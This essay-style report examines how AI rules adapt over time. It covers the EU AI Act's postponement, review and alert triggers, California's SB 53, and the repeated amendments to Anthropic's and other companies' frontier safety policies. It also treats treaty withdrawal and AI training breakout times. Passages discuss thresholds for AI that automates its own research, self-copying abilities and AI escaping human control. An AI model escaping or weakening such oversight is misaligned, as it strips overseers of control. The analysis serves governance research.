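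The case for delay was practical. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service keeps up to date, records that the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They had published one of the standards by October 2026. The Omnibus delayed the start date for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

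The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates, so if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce duties that companies don't know how to meet or pass another postponement.

Critics have attacked the delay from more than one side. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus changed little of substance and "only bought (itself) more time". Somebody who thinks the Act is too weak could make the same complaint about the delay, since legislators learn nothing from a postponement unless somebody uses the time.

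Postponement also had a lasting effect. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes its design after the start date. By moving that date, the Omnibus exempted another 16 months' worth of hiring and credit-scoring systems, as long as their makers don't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer can keep using an exempt product indefinitely. This gap will remain unless legislators close it with another amendment, but it is not irreversible in the way that publishing weights is.

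The same regulation also tightened the Act. Parliament and the Council added a ban, absent from the Commission's proposal, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Its supporters could add it to a bill that companies wanted and that was already going through the legislative process, instead of waiting for the Commission to finish a review and draft a new bill.

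### Duties to look and duties to change

The AI Act is typical of recent EU law in this respect. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* scores eight EU laws, including the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, on fourteen measures of adaptability. Six qualify their review requirements with phrases such as "where appropriate", which makes the reviews optional in practice. About three quarters require data collection on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. The Cyber Resilience Act's first review is not due until 2030.

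Schrepel is a little too hard on the AI Act. The essay says that Article 112 merely allows the Commission to propose revisions when technology changes, but under that article the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose them. The essay also says that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's list but not remove them, while Article 7 allows removal if a use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower overall protection. The main criticism still holds, because the Commission decides whether a revision is necessary and nobody else can start an amendment.

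A duty with a deadline is much easier to enforce than a duty to act when necessary. An EU law on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. Such a delay is bad when people are using the chemicals in the meantime, and enforcement that slow would be useless for a model whose weights were about to become public. Still, Sweden only had to show that the Commission had missed a deadline. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary, and France and a safety researcher would disagree about whether to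 raise or lower it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether these definitions are still appropriate and send recommendations to the legislature. The department can't change the definitions itself, and neither could the Secretary of Energy under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

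An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of both chambers vote to make it effective immediately. Suppose a new training method made the 10²⁶ threshold useless in February 2027, just after the department's first report. The next report would come by January 2028, and an ordinary bill based on it would take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the problem appeared.

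New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must report every year. Such an office can publish evidence and usually clarify terms, but it normally can't change a number written into the statute. Illinois's SB 315 copies the transparency requirements of the other two states and adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The auditor reviews whether a developer follows its own safety policy, as Fortune (2026) reported. These audits are useful, but they could find that every company complies even if the law no longer covers the most important models.

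An outdated definition does less harm in these states than it would under a ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more ambitious state bills failed and the ones that became law mostly match what companies were already doing. If a disclosure law misses a developer for two years, the public loses two years of reports, but a developer missed by a training ban can train the model the ban was meant to prevent.

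*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. The report presents this as an answer to what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. The argument is close to Winter and Bullock's, and it depends on somebody using the evidence. The report warns that early choices, including which companies the law covers, will shape the state's approach for years. It also notes that SB 53 does not yet handle the response to AI that fully automates its own research.

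A state that reopens its law may come out with a weaker one. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order got Colorado, Utah and Texas, among others, to narrow or roll back legislation, while the three frontier laws survived. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California's department could still recommend changes every January, but the state legislature could no longer make them, at least for the duties that the federal bill reserves.

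### How much changes between reviews

If some measure of capability doubles every d months and reviews come every T months, then between one review and the next it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The results depend on the doubling time, d. METR measures the longest software task that the best models complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Training efficiency has doubled more slowly, at the eight-month rate used above. The table uses both rates.

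| Time between reviews | Growth if d is 4.3 months (task length) | Growth if d is 8 months (training efficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 years | About 2,300 times | 64 times |

With a yearly review, officials who last assessed models that could do five hours' work would next assess models that could do 35 hours' work. At that rate, task length would double about eleven times in four years. This is not a forecast, because few trends last that long, but it does mean that a body reviewing the AI Act every four years can't treat its previous report as a starting point.

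Doubling the task length does not mean doubling the danger, and METR's estimates have wide margins of error, especially for the newest models. A dangerous ability may appear suddenly when a model becomes good enough at the last step of a task it had always failed. The formula gives the drift in a measurable quantity, which is what thresholds are usually based on.

A review changes nothing until the resulting amendment takes effect. If reviews are T months apart and an amendment takes L months, a development just after a review goes uncorrected for T + L months. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d) in that time. If the Commission reviewed its threshold every year and needed seven months for each change, the rule could be 19 months out of date, enough time for a 21-fold increase in task length or a fivefold increase in training efficiency. For California's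 two-year delay, the corresponding increases are 48-fold and eightfold.

Frequent reviews do little good if amendment is slow. To keep the drift within a factor of four, the review interval T plus the amendment time L can be no more than 2d, which is 8.6 months when d is 4.3 months. If an amendment takes seven months, that leaves about seven weeks between reviews. Cutting the amendment time to two months would allow a review every six and a half months, which is much easier to staff.

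A drafter could also avoid the problem by writing the expected change into the law. A threshold that halved every eight months unless the regulator decided otherwise would roughly keep pace with training efficiency. The forecast would eventually be wrong and the regulator would have to correct it, but until then the threshold would still be updated, if imperfectly. Companies could also read the scheduled thresholds for the next three years in the statute.

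### Reviews set off by events

A review can also start when something happens, such as a serious incident or a model passing a test of some dangerous skill, rather than on a fixed date. This can be much quicker, and no review is needed in a year without such an event. But it requires a test to show that the event has happened, an assessor to run or read the test, and someone with a duty to act on the result. A calendar review can start without any of these because its date is clear.

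The compute threshold is itself an event trigger. The developer counts the operations, and the duties apply automatically when the count passes 10²⁵. The trigger is reliable because operations are easy to count, but inaccurate because the count measures danger only indirectly. Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, but they may miss a capability altogether.

A test can also be accurate and too late. Incidents are the clearest example. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and an incident report is proof that the dangerous thing has already happened. So a trigger has to come early enough to cover the time needed to respond. If the response takes L months and the measured ability doubles every d months, the review should start when the ability reaches

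1 / 2^(L/d)

of the level that lawmakers want to guard against. With d at 4.3 months and L at seven, that is about a third of the level. With the slow case of 17 months, it is about one fifteenth. An alarm set that low will go off for many models that never become dangerous, and officials who have sat through several pointless reviews will be slower to start the next. Shortening L is the only remedy that reduces both the danger and the false alarms.

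The assessor can fail by being too small or too dependent on the companies it assesses. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its full powers over general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If forty models are above the threshold, the unit has less than one person per model. An outdated threshold makes this worse by adding models that cause little concern to the assessor's list.

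Inquiries triggered by an incident can be slow even after the incident is public. In late November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face breach, the European Commission was still establishing the facts about it and the summer's other incidents. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups and several researchers wrote an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computation and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

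The duty to act is the part that lawmakers most often leave out. Under the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, national authorities can ask the Commission to enforce the rules, companies that build on somebody else's model can complain, and the scientific panel can alert the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) to a systemic risk. After an alert from the panel, the Commission "may" use its powers. These requests, complaints and alerts don't start an amendment of the threshold, however many there are, and neither do California's incident reports.

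An alert could instead change the default. For example, if the scientific panel reported that a model below the threshold had dangerous abilities, then until the Commission decided, the Act could apply the stricter duties to that model and suspend any plan to publish its weights. A mistaken alert would delay the company by some weeks, but the law could limit the delay by setting the Commission a deadline and letting the company sue if the Commission missed it. The panel would become more powerful, so governments and companies would fight harder over who sat on it. Company safety policies that promise stronger protection once a model reaches a given ability also use event triggers, but the company usually provides the test, the assessor and the duty itself. Some treaties let a body of their members tighten limits quickly.

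A sensible law would require a review every year or within thirty days of an alert, whichever came earlier. The annual review covers changes that the test misses, and the alert covers sudden changes between annual reviews. Even this is too slow if the time between noticing a change and losing control of it is about three months, as in the economic model of self-accelerating AI research, because review would take thirty days and amendment seven months. Legislators would instead have to write the stricter rule in advance and have it take effect when the trigger is met, which would bring L close to zero. But they would be writing it before they knew what form the danger would take, which was Amodei's reason for not writing such rules in 2023.

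## Company safety policies revised as thresholds approached

Several AI companies have already written stricter rules for themselves in advance. Under their safety policies, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company must have stated safeguards in place, or stop training or releasing the model until it does. For example, a company might promise that once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such help and security that stops thieves from copying the weights. Twelve companies published safety policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, though Stelling and colleagues found that most keep discretion over whether to pause by using phrases such as "may consider".

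A company that promises to stop can also quickly rewrite that promise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. A new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. The Trust has no veto. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share-sale documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

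### Anthropic's eight amendments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter precautions at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. All of Anthropic's models were then at level 2, and the requirements first became demanding at level 3.

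The board has amended the policy eight times since. The main changes are sorted below by whether they tighten or loosen the company's obligations.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers level 3 |
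| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; two AI research thresholds instead of one | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, some with outside review; published safety goals | No unconditional promise to stop |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing | AI research threshold takes the harder-to-reach of two readings |
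| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: reworded threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the 2024 changes. Testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of well, and Anthropic admitted that its latest round had been three days late. It had also decided that a model with the self-copying skills it originally described did not need level 3 safeguards. No model had reached level 3, so the changes had little practical effect that year. A footnote in the same version, which mattered more later, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent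 ones, because Anthropic's own share of the added risk would then be small.

Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. Under version 2.2, the level 3 security standard no longer required protection against one group of possible thieves. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is plausible, but the timing leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company could have met the earlier standard.

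### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists, one of measures that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and one of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

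Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an image that constitutional theorists also use for precommitment.

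Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research, and Anthropic's models were close to the lower one, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's first risk report, published that same month, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

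Anthropic could have met the requirements for crossing the lower threshold with little extra work. They were level 3 security, which the company had adopted in 2025, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, much of which it had just published. The rewrite therefore did not avert an imminent pause. The requirements for the higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, were harder to meet. They called for security that could resist state-backed thieves, roughly level 4 on the five-level security scale, a level most leading laboratories had probably not reached. Version 3.0 removed the duty to stop if that security was not ready.

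### Reaching the threshold nine months later

Anthropic's current policy has one AI research threshold, which is reached if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The April 2026 amendment specified what doubling means. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, because research also depends on other inputs.

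Under the July amendment, Anthropic would also not count the threshold as crossed if AI did much of the research but only offset a slowdown that had other causes, so that overall progress stayed steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the onset of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. Both amendments fit that purpose and make the threshold harder to reach.

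Anthropic's next risk report covered 15 July, a week after the July version took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models on that date was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private data implied that progress had sped up 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. With figures this close, small differences in the definition decide the result. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

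On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened, so counting expected progress is a sensible precaution. But doing so makes the finding hard to check, because Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts.

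Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans that include recording all critical AI development work, systematically testing its models' alignment and funding ambitious security research. It does not by itself require a pause, and the pause on general releases that Anthropic announced in November was voluntary.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, where a promise to stop would matter most. In such a race, both the board and the Trust must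 approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead.

The December 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI's leadership replaced it in April 2025. The new version stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage rules, and added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also promised to halt development of any model at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Two months before the revision, OpenAI had warned that its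 models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and in July 2025 it treated one as having reached that threshold.

Google DeepMind has both loosened and tightened its Frontier Safety Framework since first publishing it in May 2024. In February 2025 the company added that it might adopt the protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones, since protection by one company would do little for society. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Its models triggered an early warning for hacking skills in 2025 but were further from the AI research thresholds. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the research thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

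Meta's February 2025 framework defined its threshold by comparison with rivals. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and could not be made safe. If a competitor released an equally capable model, Meta's would no longer be unique, and the promise would not apply even though Meta had amended nothing. This resembles the marginal-risk test for open models, and it is reasonable when the competitor's release is permanent. But a competitor that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it, while Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights, could not withdraw a model after release. The framework could therefore allow Meta to make an irreversible release because a competitor had made a reversible one.

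Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor slows this but does not prevent it, because the least careful company still determines how far the others may go.

### The case for revising

A company that could never amend its policy would still be using tests and definitions from 2023. Some of those were guesses, including the self-copying threshold, and Anthropic found tests it had specified in advance soon became outdated. Experts have not settled on better ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, and reports that emerging AI practice often conflicts with established risk management.

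Outsiders also learned more under the later versions. METR was twice able to dispute Anthropic's reasoning in public after seeing unpublished material. Published goals also seem to have produced some work. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its safety filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such workarounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. However, the company had chosen a goal it thought it could meet, and missing it would not have stopped anything.

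The argument about rivals is the most serious. In the earlier illustration of two governments, waiting was no longer worthwhile once a rival was likely enough to cross the threshold first, and Anthropic thinks it is in a similar position. This argument supports an exception for when a careless competitor is about to overtake Anthropic, and the policy had included such an exception since 2024. It is a weaker reason for removing the general promise in February 2026, when, by Anthropic's own account, that situation had not yet arisen.

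### The critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. But he also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He would still like companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

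On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

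The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published every version of the policy with a list of changes, and the February rewrite made headlines. But Zinner found no announcement of the November threshold finding outside the securities filing. The signatories disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which wants a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to accelerate AI. Their agreement is evidence that they distrust the company, but not that they support any particular rule.

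Amodei's essay of 30 November, twelve days later, gives the company's general defence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that competitors copy good practices when these help a company recruit. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is an if-then promise too, but it has no published test, and Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met.

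### How far the record can settle the dispute

Of Anthropic's eight amendments, four both tightened and loosened the policy, two only loosened it, one only tightened it, and one is unclear. Most of the stricter changes concern what Anthropic must disclose and who may check it, while most of the looser ones concern when it must act or stop. By late 2026, outsiders knew far more about the company's risks than in 2023, but they had weaker commitments to hold it to.

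The timing of the amendments does not reveal their motive. A company trying to escape its commitments would revise a threshold as its models approached it, but so would an honest one, because people examine a definition closely only when they have to apply it. The direction of the changes is better evidence. If Anthropic were only correcting errors, some amendments to the AI research threshold should have made it easier to reach, but both amendments since the rewrite have made it harder. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because two amendments are a small sample and competitive pressure grew during the same months.

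One company's record also cannot show what would have happened under a fixed rule. Level 3 is the only one of Anthropic's thresholds that clearly required it to act under the original promise, and it did, though to a standard it had just narrowed. The next important threshold came less than nine months after the company dropped its promise to stop. Version 2.2 might not have applied in November, because its threshold concerned what a model could do, not what the company expected of future models. If it had applied, the board could have amended it that week.

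Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state could therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking version 3.4, but not for replacing version 2.2. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments across the industry had weakened and that, without change logs, outsiders could not easily tell a legitimate correction from a retreat. The duty to justify changes may help with this problem.

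## Treaty withdrawal clauses and the time a breakout takes

A company can replace its safety policy in a day, but a state that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice and then wait. Arms treaties commonly set this notice period at three, six or twelve months. The wait protects other states less if the departing state is already close to what the treaty forbids.

### The law of leaving

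The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies rules for treaties that lack their own. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles in the convention that deal with ending or leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty says nothing about withdrawal, Article 56 allows a state to leave without the other parties' consent only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

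Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A government could hardly use this article to leave an AI treaty because AI had advanced quickly, since the drafters would have expected that. Proof that superintelligence was safe might be a better ground. If another party objected, the two would have to look for a settlement before the state could rely on the article.

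Under Article 70, leaving a treaty releases a state from future duties but, unless the treaty provides otherwise, does not affect rights or situations the treaty has already created. A state that lawfully bought 100,000 AI chips as a member would still own them after it left. It would also remain responsible for breaches committed before its exit took effect (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*), but that responsibility would not undo a training run.

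### Why states insist on an exit

Governments ask for withdrawal clauses because they can't foresee how a treaty will turn out. Such a clause insures them against a bad outcome, which makes more states willing to join and perhaps to accept stricter duties than they would if they could never leave. But each member also has to plan for the others leaving, so it has less reason to invest in the treaty.

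Treaty withdrawals are uncommon but not extremely rare. Between 1945 and 2004, states filed 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Some were routine, as when a state leaves an old labour convention on joining its replacement. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counts only cases in which one state leaves while the others stay bound, and finds 572 between 1945 and 2010, or about one for every 130 ratifications.

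These averages are a poor guide to a treaty that restrains a powerful technology, because the state with the most to gain from leaving is also the one whose exit matters most. Schmidt also finds that, over the seven years after a state leaves, the treaty's other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it, while non-members treat it much as before. A government that expected superintelligence to determine the course of the century would not stay in a treaty to avoid a loss of that size.

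### Four arms-control cases

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody else judges whether they qualify. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two suspect sites. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because by its count almost all of the three months had already passed in 1993. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for pausing one, and the NPT's members have never formally settled whether North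 Korea's exit was valid.

A new three-month notice period would probably have changed little. North Korea already had about 8,000 spent fuel rods from a reactor it had run while it was a party to the treaty, and at the end of December 2002 it had expelled the inspectors monitoring them. It extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond before the test, but the Security Council didn't impose its first broad sanctions until five days after it.

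The NPT also began with a time limit. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods, and did not list ending it as an option. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, alongside promises on disarmament and a stronger review process. Some states without nuclear weapons had preferred renewable terms, because each renewal would have let them press the nuclear powers to disarm. The indefinite extension removed that leverage, but every member kept its right to leave on three months' notice.

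The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had no end date and a six-month notice period. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Crews broke ground on missile silos in Alaska two days later and installed the first interceptor in July 2004. Russia had 31 months' warning between the notice and the first interceptor, and the system was too small to stop its arsenal. Russia still responded the day after the treaty ended by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 arms treaty that had never entered into force.

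New START expired in early February 2026 without either party withdrawing. The 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for ten years and allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to Mamrov (2026) in *Гатилов*, a report on a Russian state broadcaster's website. The United States wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

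Those six months ran out in August, when Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but their agreement set no limit on weapons. Much of this account comes from Russian officials and media, who have a reason to blame Washington.

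A Russian envoy quoted by Mamrov conceded that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, but said Washington was ready to load stored ones onto existing missiles. Either side could do that within months, and the other could match it. The lapse is dangerous but reversible, because both sides could take the warheads off again under a later treaty.

### Notice plus breakout time

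*Breakout time* is how long a party that stops complying needs to reach the forbidden capability. Let N be the notice period and B the breakout time that remains when the notice runs out. Let D be the time other states need to detect what the leaver is doing, and A the time they need to act on it. They are protected only if

N + B > D + A

If a state announces its exit and waits, D is close to zero. A state that cheats in secret gives no notice, so N is zero and B alone has to exceed D + A. Even when the condition holds, as it did with North Korea, the other states still have to agree on a response.

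For uranium weapons, breakout time usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The NPT also requires three months' notice of withdrawal. If Iran had left the treaty openly while keeping to the deal, other governments would have had about 15 months before it had enough enriched uranium for a bomb. If it had cheated, they would have had about 12. Either would be enough if they needed one month to detect a breakout and six to act. With the earlier breakout time, they would have had five or six months after an open withdrawal and only two or three if Iran had cheated.

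The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. In July 2024 the US secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. The NPT required three months' notice of withdrawal, so an open exit would have given other states less than four months' warning, while a secret one would have given them almost none. Building a usable weapon from the uranium would have taken longer, so these figures understate the time before Iran could have had one.

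For AI, the nearest equivalent is the time needed to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP at half their top speed. Each chip therefore performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and training a model with F operations on n chips takes

B = F / (n × 10¹⁵) seconds

Nobody knows how much computation, F, a superintelligent model would need. The table assumes 10²⁷, ten times the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The last column assumes that F halves every eight months for five more years, which reduces it by a factor of about 180.

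| Chips the state can use | Training time now | Training time after five years of efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 15 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 1.5 hours |

Suppose other states need two months to detect a forbidden training run and another six to act, and a state with 100,000 chips can finish the run in four months. If that state gave twelve months' notice and waited for the notice period to end before training, the others would have 16 months to respond. If it started training in secret, they would have only four of the eight months they need. Experiments and failed runs would slow a real project down, but a government could do many of the experiments while still in the treaty.

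The formula also gives the maximum number of chips a state can safely hold outside other states' control. For B to exceed eight months, n must be below about 48,000 now and about 260 after the five years of efficiency gains. A twelve-month notice period does not raise either limit, because a state that cheats does not give notice.

### What members take with them

The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and some of that technology shortens the path to a bomb. An AI treaty would face the same problem. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could lawfully own large clusters of AI chips, which gives states a reason to join. But a member that doubles its chips also halves its breakout time.

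The draft tries to limit the build-up in advance. Chip sales between members are approved by default, since chips wear out within a few years, but sales of chipmaking machines need the agreement of both the United States and China. The two countries could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

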